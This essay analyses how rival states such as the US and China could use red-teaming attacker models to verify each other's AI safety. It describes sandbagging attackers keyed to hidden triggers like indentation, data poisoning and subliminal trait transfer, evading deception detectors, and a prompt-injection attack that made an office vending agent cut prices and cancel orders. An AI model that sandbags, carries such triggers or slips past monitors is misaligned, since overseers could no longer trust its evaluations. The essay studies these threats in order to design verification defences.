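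A stolen attacker model could do serious damage to the state that brought it, because it would probably have been trained mainly against that state's own models. If the US government took GPT-Red to Beijing and lost control of it there, China would have a proven tool for attacking American AI agents.

Even if the attacker's weights stayed secret, the tested state would keep a record of the attacker's probes and could train its next model to resist them. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw, if it is present, on the first visit, and this training cuts the chance to 20% on the second. If the verifying state put the probability of the flaw at 50% before each visit, finding nothing would lower that probability to 33% after the first visit but only to 44% after the second.

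The probes can also reveal knowledge unrelated to AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information. If the probes include questions a weapons expert would ask, the other side can learn from them what the expert considers important. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander proposed that China and the United States exchange information on how to red-team models for biological and chemical weapons. States that had done so would have fewer secrets to lose in a test, but only because they had already shared some of them.

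For these reasons a verifying state may well hold back its best attacker, which weakens the argument that it has no motive to send a poor one. It would at least know how much weaker the attacker it sent was, and could give a clean result less weight. The tested state would not know this, nor would any other government that the tested state hoped to reassure with the result.

Training a new attacker for each visit would keep its probes unfamiliar to the tested state, but few governments could repeatedly afford training on the scale of GPT-Red's. Retraining an old attacker on new practice targets is cheaper, but some of its attack patterns would remain, and the tested state would have records of them from the last visit.

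## Can an attacker supplied by the tested state be trusted?

Most of the risks of a foreign attacker disappear if the tested state provides the attacker itself. The tested state needn't fear a break-in, because no rival's model runs beside its own, and the verifying state doesn't risk losing an attacker. The tested state could also train its attacker against the target for as long as it liked, since neither the transcripts nor the new weights would leave its premises.

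The tested state may also own the strongest attacker model available. This matters most when a trailing state wants to test its rival's best model, because the trailing state's own general-purpose attackers would probably find few flaws in a more capable target, while the leader has attackers as capable as the target.

A developer can also give its own attacker information that it would be unlikely to give a foreign one. During training, *GPT-Red* often received the probabilities that the target had assigned to the words in its own output, and sometimes a full record of what the target had done. Such feedback can show that a failed attack nearly worked. OpenAI also had a series of its own models for the attacker to practise on, and GPT-Red found working attacks against every GPT-5 model before GPT-5.6.

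The law may also favour a domestic attacker. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to store personal information and "important data" inside the country and to get approval before sending them abroad. American export controls and investment reviews can block deals that would give certain countries access to AI technology. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside party that has tested a Chinese model before its release.

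If the tested state's attacker finds a failure, the verifying state has extra reason to believe it, because the tested state did not want to find one. A result showing no failures is harder to believe, even if everyone involved is honest.

### A target that has trained against its own attacker

A company that builds a strong attacker will normally use it to fix its own models. OpenAI added prompt injections written by GPT-Red to the training of GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on its main models since GPT-5.2. It then tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red in scenarios from the public competition where people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. It had succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, though attempts may have been counted differently for the two figures.

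OpenAI calls this a held-out exercise because GPT-5.6 had not trained on its scenarios, but the model had trained against the same attacker, GPT-Red. The figure therefore shows that training against GPT-Red on one set of tasks also protects GPT-5.6 from GPT-Red on another. It doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker that uses different methods. OpenAI ran the exercise on an internal copy of the competition, without its products' other protections, so GPT-Red would probably succeed even less often against the finished product.

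GPT-5.6 did less well on harder tests. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on another model, used the weaker half in training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept some sets of tasks out of training, along with all agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI says scoring errors can keep any model from reaching 100%, so they account for some of the shortfall. Even so, the same model can fail in under 4% of attempts or in almost half, depending on how the tester picks the attacks.

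Some of the improvement clearly comes from learning to resist the methods GPT-Red uses most. In one, the attacker writes text that imitates the target's private reasoning. When these attacks came through the chat, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

OpenAI also replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. None worked on GPT-5.6, apart from one apparent success that OpenAI attributed to a grading mistake. But these attacks targeted earlier models, and nobody revised them after seeing GPT-5.6 resist.

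*GPT-Red* reports no test of GPT-5.6 by an outside attacker that could adapt to it. The closest evidence comes from the small attacker in *Climbing the Hill*. Its failure against two GPT-5.6 models supports OpenAI's claim only weakly, because it was still early in training. Once trained, it succeeded on almost half of its tasks against the newer GPT-6-Luna. OpenAI had said it would keep training its models against increasingly strong attackers. If it did so with GPT-6-Luna, a model that resists its developer's attacker can still be quite vulnerable to someone else's.

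If a developer's attacker can find 90 of a model's 100 flaws and the engineers fix all 90, the attacker will then find nothing, because it can't find the ten that remain. On any other model, it might find nine flaws in ten. A verifying state that relied on that figure, and began by estimating a 50% chance of a flaw, would lower that estimate to 9% after a clean result. For this model, however, *q* is zero, so a clean result is no evidence that the model has no flaws. The repairs have made the model safer, but the verifying state would learn more from the repair records than from the test.

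The tested state could avoid this problem by training a second attacker and never using it to improve the target. The verifying state would then have to take its word for that or monitor the target's training.

### What deliberate weakening does to a clean result

A tested state could also weaken its attacker on purpose, for instance by training it to give up early or to overlook one kind of flaw. This would lower *q*, the chance in the earlier formula that the attacker finds the flaw if there is one. If the target has no flaw, the result is clean however strong the attacker is. Weakening the attacker therefore makes a clean result more likely only when there is a flaw, and a state with a flaw to hide has the most reason to do it.

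Let *w* be the chance that a state whose model has the flaw weakens its attacker, and *r* the chance that the weakened attacker still finds the flaw. The chance of detection, given a flaw, is then:

(1 − *w*)*q* + *wr*

This replaces *q* in the earlier formula. The table assumes that the verifying state puts the chance of a flaw at 50% before the test, that an honest attacker would find it 90% of the time, and that a weakened one would find it 5% of the time.

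| Chance that a state with a flaw weakens its attacker | Chance that the test finds the flaw | Flaw still there after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9% |
| 20% | 73% | 21% |
| 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 80% | 22% | 44% |
| 100% | 5% | 49% |

In the last row, the clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 49%, so the test provides almost no information.

A verifying state could easily underestimate *w*. Suppose half of all models have flaws, and the verifying state believes that tested states weaken one attacker in ten. If they did this at random, a clean result would leave a 16% chance of a flaw. But if only states with flawed models do it, they weaken one in five of their attackers, and the chance is 21%.

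Examining the attacker beforehand could restore much of the lost information. If the examiners notice weakening with probability *d* and never accuse an honest attacker, a flawed model gets past both the examination and the test with probability:

(1 − *w*)(1 − *q*) + *w*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)

Even if every state with a flaw weakened its attacker, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would fall back to 9% if examiners caught nine in ten of the weakened attackers. If they caught half, it would be 32%. Experiments suggest that examiners are not yet close to catching nine in ten, and that they wrongly flag many models that have not been weakened.

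### The British auditing games

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), UK AISI and its partners tested whether experts can spot this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of the same size had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had made them.

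The red team built both sandbaggers by training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the answers of a much smaller Llama unless a secret signal appeared in the input. It gave two of the honest models odd habits to attract suspicion. The blue team could compare every model with the small Llama, which it knew to be honest. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging, before and after it was allowed to train the models.

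| Model | What the red team had done | Confidence without training | Confidence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it sandbag on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it sandbag only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

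In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying out prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It then got two right, while tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. (The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to give at least 90% to sandbaggers and at most 50% to honest models.)

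The blue team missed Cedar at first because its mistakes were ones that a real, weaker model makes, so nothing in its transcripts looked deliberate. The team wrongly suspected Yew, a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, because it expected more from a model of that apparent size and read ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging. In an easier practice game with two cruder sandbaggers, the blue team caught one, had some suspicion of the other and accused no honest model.

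These were general-purpose models answering questions and doing set tasks, not attackers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the set-up is quite similar to a tested state supplying the attacker, because the red team trained the models to fool the examiners. A government would also have much more time and money than four people.

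When a verifying state compares the supplied attacker with others, an attacker trained to imitate a weaker one would look like an honest weak attacker, while one that really is weak might look sabotaged. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a general loss of ability relatively easy to detect with performance tests in *AI Integrity*, a report on how states and others might tamper with AI models. That is true if the examiner knows how able the model was before, but a tested state that had weakened its attacker would be unlikely to share that information.

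Comparing the supplied attacker with another would be more informative on the actual target. If a modest open-weight attacker repeatedly broke the target where the supposedly strong supplied one had failed, the tested state would need to explain the difference. It could say that it had trained its attacker on other models, and the verifying state would struggle to disprove this.

### Why an attacker that recognises a trial run defeats it

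Trial runs on models with known flaws would expose an attacker that is weak against every model, but not one that is weak only against the real target. For example, the verifying state might start out believing there is a 50% chance that the target has a flaw. If the attacker found 90% of flaws in the trials but only 5% in the real test, the state would put the chance of a flaw after a clean result at 9% when it should be 49%.

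The tested state is unusually well placed to make the attacker underperform against the target, because it builds both models. The attacker reads every answer the target gives, so engineers could train the target to format some answers in a particular way and train the attacker to weaken its attacks whenever it sees that format. The reference models in the trial wouldn't use the format, so the attacker would attack them at full strength.

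The signal could be as small as a change in indentation. Oak sandbagged when the description of its software tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and worked at full strength when it was indented by two. Banerjee and Aarne also describe hidden triggers that work only in combination, so the altered behaviour does not appear during a developer's internal tests. An attacker might not even need a signal if it can recognise the target by its style.

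No number of trial runs can, in principle, rule out a hidden trigger that makes the attacker model hold back. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Someone can alter any classifier so that a secret key changes its output, and a person who lacks the key and can only query the original and altered versions has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. The theorem doesn't directly cover an attacker model, which writes text, but whether to hold back is a yes-or-no decision of the kind a classifier makes.

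The best defence would be to make the trial look exactly like the test. The verifying state could ask for copies of the real target, have a few flaws it chose trained into some of them, and run the attacker against all the copies in random order. If the target's answers contained a signal telling the attacker to hold back, the attacker would hold back against the flawed copies too, and the verifying state would notice. But the tested state would have to either let a rival's engineers retrain its most valuable model or do the retraining itself, in which case it would learn which flaws to let the attacker find.

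A separate program could standardise the formatting of the target's answers and rephrase them before the attacker reads them. This would take fewer resources and would destroy a signal like Oak's indentation. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input. That defence works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, and someone who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. Rephrasing would likewise fail to remove a signal carried by the content of an answer. It would also make the attacker somewhat less effective, because attacks often depend on an answer's exact wording.

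### Retraining the attacker to recover what it withholds

The verifying state could try to train away a hidden weakness instead of looking for it. This worked better than anything else in the auditing games. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one worked example, written by a stronger model. Cedar then performed better than it did with its secret signal. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis showed that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points.

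Some honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, which is one reason the blue team kept suspecting it. The size of the gain can also mislead, since the secret signal raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training to remove possible sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for proving that sandbagging took place. Two states could likewise retrain every supplied attacker routinely, so that neither has to accuse the other.

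The training examples have to come from the kind of task on which the model holds back. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but would not have exposed Oak. So exposing an attacker that holds back only against the real target may require examples of probes that work on that target, and a verifying state that already had enough of these would hardly need the attacker.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) offers some hope to a trailing state, because it deals with models more capable than the people or models checking them. The researchers tested sandbagging models on mathematics, science and programming problems. They first trained the models on worked examples from a weak supervisor, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from the same supervisor. The combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with a small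 Llama model as supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Neither step was reliable alone. Without the examples, reinforcement learning nearly always taught the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes.

According to the abstract, as listed by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, the method works only if the model can't tell training from later use. A model that can tell may perform well throughout training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. An attacker that recognises the real target by a signal in its answers could do this, unless it was retrained on the real target with the signal present. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that one of their hidden triggers can survive standard further training.

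Retraining also defeats much of the purpose of using the tested state's attacker. The tested state offered its own attacker partly to avoid giving a rival access to the weights or control over the training, and the verifying state would need at least one of these to retrain it. Brotz defines the supplier as the last party to have sole control, so a verifying state that did the retraining alone would become the supplier.

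### Inspecting the weights

An examiner who has the attacker's weights can monitor its internal activity while it works. In the auditing games, the blue team built deception detectors, which compare a model's internal activity with its activity when told to be honest or dishonest. The detectors gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. They also raised false alarms whenever Baobab or Oak used a double negative, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result for Cedar. The rules forbade the red team from training its models to evade such detectors, but a government would face no such rule. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of evasion succeeded.

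Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, had more success with small models that sandbagged on multiple-choice science questions. In their account, the model's early layers encode the intention to sandbag along a single direction in its internal activity, and a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. Resetting the signal to its honest value at one layer in between recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 trained or prompted versions and closed a median of 96% of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance.

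The same intervention failed at every layer when the researchers had trained the model with a method that alters its internal activity across many layers at once. A second technique still recovered the ability by inserting stored traces of the model reading its password. Tan and colleagues report that the password's exact content made surprisingly little difference, so an examiner might not need to know it precisely.

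Both techniques rely on recordings of the model at full strength, which Tan and colleagues had because they built the sandbaggers. A verifying state might get a similar baseline by recording the attacker's internal activity during a successful trial run, then comparing it with a recording from the real test. It would then have to distinguish the effect of sandbagging from differences caused by the change of target. Nobody is known to have tried this on an attacker model. The three models in the study were also small, with only 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

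Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, an examiner with the weights and the training data has no feasible way to tell an altered model from a clean one. One kind learns from random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For the first kind of model, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and for the second, the problem of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. The proofs don't extend to large language models trained in the usual way, but they do mean that an examiner who finds no alteration can't assume the model is clean.

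The newer paper *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows the limits of a common method of planting triggers, in which the trigger enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, an examiner with the weights and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. A trigger too complicated to learn can't enter a model this way. Tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

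This gives a verifying state little protection. It would have no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko doesn't claim that an examiner could tell whether a trigger exists. A state that trains its own attacker can also use other methods, such as tampering with the random numbers used in training or editing the weights directly. The cryptographic constructions Kaneko discusses rely on those methods.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The tested state would prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers supplied by the verifying state. Producing this proof takes considerably more computing power than the training itself, so it would be very difficult for an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. The method also assumes a standard training procedure that both sides know in advance. The researchers leave open the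 case where the trainer contributes its own expertise, as a tested state with the best attacker would.

### When factories chose their own auditors

All these checks look for tampering, but a tested state can also get a misleading result just by choosing which attacker to send. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a similar choice in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants picked and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

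In a two-year field experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for some plants to give auditors a reason to report accurately. The auditors falsely declared far fewer plants compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution. If the comparison holds, a more independent attacker could improve both the report and the model, because a developer that expects an honest test has a reason to fix its model beforehand.

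The people who choose the attacker model have an interest in a clean result. They could train ten attackers in good faith, run all of them on the target in private, and send one that found nothing. If each attacker misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Suppose the flaw was as likely to exist as not before testing, and the chosen attacker would miss it again in the official test. A clean result would then leave a 39% chance that the flaw exists, instead of the 9% implied by the attacker's 10% miss rate. Examiners could inspect the attacker closely and find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from how it was chosen.

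The Gujarat auditors reported figures just under the limit, and a clever tested state would do the same rather than aim for a perfect result. An attacker that found a few minor failures but missed a serious one would still seem thorough. If two states had agreed that a model may fail on at most 5% of goals, the verifying state should examine a result of 4% more closely than one of 1%.

Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies that pay their own auditors. They compare it with the rubber-stamping of accounts before the 2008 financial crisis, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

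Within one country, a government can change who picks and pays the auditor. Nobody can impose such a change on the United States and China, so a verifying state would have to bargain for it. The verifying state could ask to pick at random from all the attackers the tested state had trained, but the only list of them would come from the tested state.

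## Could the two states train one attacker together?

States that distrust each other's attackers could train one together, much as Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Castro's *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) proposed joint red-team exercises.

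No public record shows two rival governments training an AI model together, but research on checking training runs suggests how they could do it:

1. The two states choose an open-weight base model, which both can download and examine.
2. Each contributes goals, practice targets and examples of attacks, and reads what the other has contributed.
3. Both teams read the training software and the judge's instructions and approve a final version.
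4. They train the attacker on computers in a building that both states guard, with no outside connection.
5. The software saves the weights at short intervals. Both teams record a fingerprint of each saved version, along with the order of the data and the random numbers used.
6. Either team can pick any stretch of the run, repeat it from the saved weights and check that it ends at the next fingerprint.
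7. Both states put their seals on the finished copies.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls such a log a training transcript. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the states would have to make spot checks. Suppose a state repeats 100 of the run's 1,000 stretches, chosen at random. The state has about a 65% chance of noticing if its rival tampered with ten stretches, but only a 10% chance if the rival tampered with one.

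A developer training alone might also forge a second transcript that leads to exactly the same weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines tests for detecting such forgeries. Two states that record every fingerprint during the run need these tests less, because neither can rewrite the record later.

If repeating a stretch of training gives a different result, the states need a way to settle who is right. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the parties compare fingerprints until they find the exact step where their results diverge. A judge then repeats only a small part of the training.

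This works only if honest repeats match exactly, and normally they don't. Chips of different designs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *Verde* (2025) fixes the order with special software, which increases computation by about 60% for a Llama model with a billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used the same approach for a whole pretraining run and released software that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer. The core calculations ran several times slower than usual, and the special software is proprietary, so two governments would first need permission to read it. A joint attacker would also need a fuller log that includes every probe, answer and reward, because it learns from exchanges during the run, while pretraining uses data fixed in advance.

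A jointly trained attacker would give the states a result that neither could easily disown. If the attacker broke the American model, Washington couldn't claim that Beijing had rigged it without explaining how American engineers had failed to notice. If it found nothing, Beijing couldn't easily say that Washington had supplied a weak attacker. The states would also share the cost. But joint projects can be slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, a fusion reactor that rival states are building together and that is nine years behind schedule. An attacker that arrived even one year late might be of little use against current models.

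### Would each state hold back its best attacks?

Each state has good reasons to keep its best attacks to itself, because its intelligence service may want to use them and they may also work on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues add that techniques for drawing out a model's full ability on dangerous tasks are sensitive to share, because a rival can use them to improve its own models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as an instruction that raised performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some reasoning models.

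Suppose an American attacker would find a certain flaw 80% of the time and a Chinese one 60%. If their methods worked independently, an attacker that combined them would find the flaw 92% of the time. If each state contributed only enough to find the flaw half as often as its own attacker would, the joint attacker would find it less often than either state's attacker alone. The last column assumes a 50% chance of a flaw before the test.

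| Attacker | Chance of finding the flaw | Flaw still there after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| American attacker alone | 80% | 17% |
| Chinese attacker alone | 60% | 29% |
| Joint attacker, nothing withheld | 92% | 7% |
| Joint attacker, each contribution half as effective | 58% | 30% |

Withholding attacks matters less if the attacker can discover them during training. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacker began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later learned to imitate the target's private reasoning. OpenAI says the attacker found this method independently, and other researchers discovered it at about the same time. A joint attacker might likewise learn a method that one state had kept secret.

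Training is less likely to make up for missing expert knowledge, such as which questions would matter to someone building a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal to exchange red-teaming methods in this area would help, but only if the states shared what they knew.

A verifying state can at least estimate how much weaker the joint attacker is than its own best attacker by running both at home against the same open-weight models. If the joint attacker found far less, the state would know to give a clean result less weight. It would have to make this comparison before the copies were sealed, or else in the jointly guarded building, where its private attacker might be at risk.

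### Training against a shared attacker

If both states have a copy of the attacker, each can train its model to resist it before the test. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows how well this can work, and a clean result would then be little evidence that the model resists other attackers. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming must keep adapting as attackers and defenders change. In one of OpenAI's self-play runs, early versions of the attacker were poor, and later versions did better against nearly every version of the target. A joint attacker that stopped training while its targets continued would fall behind.

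The states could keep the only copies of the attacker under joint seal until the test. But a log detailed enough to repeat parts of the training may be enough to repeat all of it. If the software makes training exactly repeatable, a state that took the log home could rebuild an identical attacker. The log would therefore have to stay in the guarded building too, with the spot checks done there.

Each state would still know the base model, the software and the contributed data, and could train a similar attacker for practice. It is uncertain how much this would help. In *Climbing the Hill*, one attacker ended up far weaker than another because its first practice target was different, so an imitation could differ considerably from the original. The states could make such a difference more likely by choosing some of the training goals at random inside the building.

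A better safeguard is for each state to record, before the joint training starts, the fingerprint of the model it will submit. A state couldn't then train that model against the finished attacker without changing the fingerprint. But the model would be several months old by the time of the test, and the developer might have released a newer one. The states would also need a new attacker for each test.

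Training against the joint attacker isn't always cheating. If the two states mainly want safer models, they could both use the attacker to find and repair flaws, then test the repaired models with something else. The joint attacker would no longer be a trustworthy test, but both states would gain some protection against criminals who use similar attacks.

### Could one state poison the training data?

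In mutual testing, both states' models will face the joint attacker, so each state has a reason to plant training examples that teach the attacker to give up when it recognises that state's model. If both succeeded, the attacker would give up in both tests, and each state would wrongly conclude that the other's model was safe.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many such examples it takes. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The poisoning worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The amount of clean text made little difference, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. The 250 documents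 made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

A joint attacker would start from a finished base model, and a second experiment is closer to those conditions. Souly and colleagues retrained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples were needed to teach it this behavior. The model also ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so testers would be unlikely to activate the behavior by accident.

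These were simple behaviours, and teaching an attacker to hold back convincingly might take more examples. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened one of the triggers. But the researchers didn't have a government's budget, and they weren't trying to poison a training run while a rival's engineers watched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification.

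Each state can read the other's contribution to look for poisoned examples. If a state supplied 100,000 examples and had poisoned 250, an examiner who read 1,000 at random would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the poisoned ones. The examiner would notice an example full of gibberish, but probably would not suspect one in which an attacker gives up after a few reasonable attempts.

### Can harmless-looking data pass on a hidden trait?

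Reading the data helps even less if the poison isn't in its meaning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model could pass on a trait through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only when both models came from the same base model.

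A joint attacker built on an open-weight base model meets this condition. Either state could secretly train a copy of the base model to hold back, have that copy write innocent-looking examples, and contribute them to the joint training data.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that more complicated traits can spread this way. They trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a second model on number sequences from the first. The second model answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In another experiment, a model trained on numbers from one that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

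In both cases, the second model learned from the probabilities the first had assigned to possible next words, which carry more information than the text alone. Two states could agree to contribute only text. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred the French trigger through text alone, but needed 4.5 million number sequences to do it. A pool of 100,000 examples may be too small for a trigger to spread through text. Ordinary skills seem to transfer with less data. Training on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

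The training method also matters. All these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that animal preferences stopped spreading when all of a model's weights were trained. The effect was fragile even with LoRA. In one test, a model named wolves about 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% without it. The states could therefore train all the weights as a precaution, although nobody has shown that this also blocks hidden triggers.

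Other defences are poorly suited to two contributors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that uses several datasets for the same task and suppresses traits that only a minority of them carry. With one dataset from each state, there is no majority. The method also only keeps a model from showing the trait, so the model can still learn it.

The states would do better to contribute as few examples as possible. In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes its own probes, so the states could supply just goals and practice targets, using models that are already public as the targets. A state could still favour goals that steer the attacker away from weaknesses in that state's model, but its rival could read every goal and add others.

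### Would a joint attacker arm the weaker state?

An attacker model that is good at testing AI systems can also be used to attack them. After letting GPT-Red practise on a simulation, OpenAI tested it on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A government with a similar attacker could use it against agents that handle payments or official files.

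The state with the weaker attackers would gain more from training one jointly. The other state would give its rival a better weapon and get little in return except a more credible test. Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about cooperation between rivals: whether it advances dangerous AI abilities in general, whether it helps one rival catch up, whether it exposes secrets, and whether it gives someone a chance to do harm. They consider verification research and shared written protocols easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Joint attacker training involves both harder areas, since the states would share computers and evaluation methods and might have to give each other access to the systems under test.

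Rivals sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that these were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An attacker model is harder to separate from its offensive use.

The political conditions for joint training are also poor. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Trump doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead, and experts don't expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

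Keeping every copy in the guarded building would reduce the danger, because neither state could use the attacker elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues also note that rivals can more easily notice each other's progress on a shared system. The engineers would still take home what they had learned, but OpenAI has already published much of its general approach in *GPT-Red*.

The leading state could also insist on a weaker base model. Its rival would then gain less, but the attacker would be less likely to find flaws in a much more capable target. This problem is the hardest to solve because the same features make an attacker useful for testing and dangerous to share.

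### A shared base that each state adapts in private

As a compromise, the states could train a basic attacker together, then each adapt its own copy just before the test. Each would add its secret attacks and practise on whatever models it liked, then bring the adapted copy to its rival's laboratory.

Neither state would then have to reveal its best attacks during training. The tested state could still prepare for the shared base, but not for the attacker it would face. Late practice can make an attacker much stronger, as it did in *Climbing the Hill*, and it might also weaken a trigger planted in the shared data. But the compromise makes the weapon problem worse, because each state takes a copy home.

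It also brings back most of the distrust that joint training was meant to remove. The tested state would again have to admit a foreign model whose final training it hadn't seen, and that model would no longer match the joint fingerprint. If the test found nothing, other governments would again have to take the verifying state's word that it had tried hard.

The states could limit the adaptation to a small LoRA add-on and leave the approved base unchanged. The tested state would then know exactly which weights were new, but not what they did. Even a small add-on could be harmful, since the French trigger that Dubiński and colleagues transferred through text fitted into the smallest possible kind of LoRA add-on.

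A more promising version would leave all the weights unchanged and let the verifying state give the attacker written guidance at the start of the test. OpenAI found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice on strategy. The attacker's fingerprint would still match, and the tested state could inspect the guidance for anything unrelated to the test. Inspecting it would reveal the secret attacks, but too late for the tested state to prepare its own model if it had already recorded that model's fingerprint. The verifying state would have to decide which attacks were worth revealing for one test.

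## Would an attacker from a neutral third party be better?

A third party could train an attacker that neither state has seen, so neither could train its model to resist that attacker. Each state could also share its best attack methods with the third party in confidence, whereas joint training would reveal them to its rival. An outsider with no stake in the result would have no reason to weaken the attacker.

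A neutral third party could supply the attacker only if both rivals trusted it and it could build an attacker strong enough to test their best models. No known candidate meets both conditions.

### Who could supply one today?

Britain probably has the most relevant experience of any third country. UK AISI has tested Kimi K3 with the US government, and tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In the opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put UK AISI's yearly budget at almost $90 million, about six times the $15 million they give for CAISI, the American institute. Both figures are best treated as approximate because they don't come from official accounts.

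Beijing would have reservations about Britain as the supplier, because Britain is a close American ally and its institute's known early access has come from American companies. Singapore may be easier for Beijing to accept. Its AI Safety Institute has led tests involving several countries, but it isn't known to have built an attacker model.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, don't answer to a government. But they need the developers' permission to see anything that isn't public. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. They also write that developers can substantially influence what an evaluator tests and publishes.

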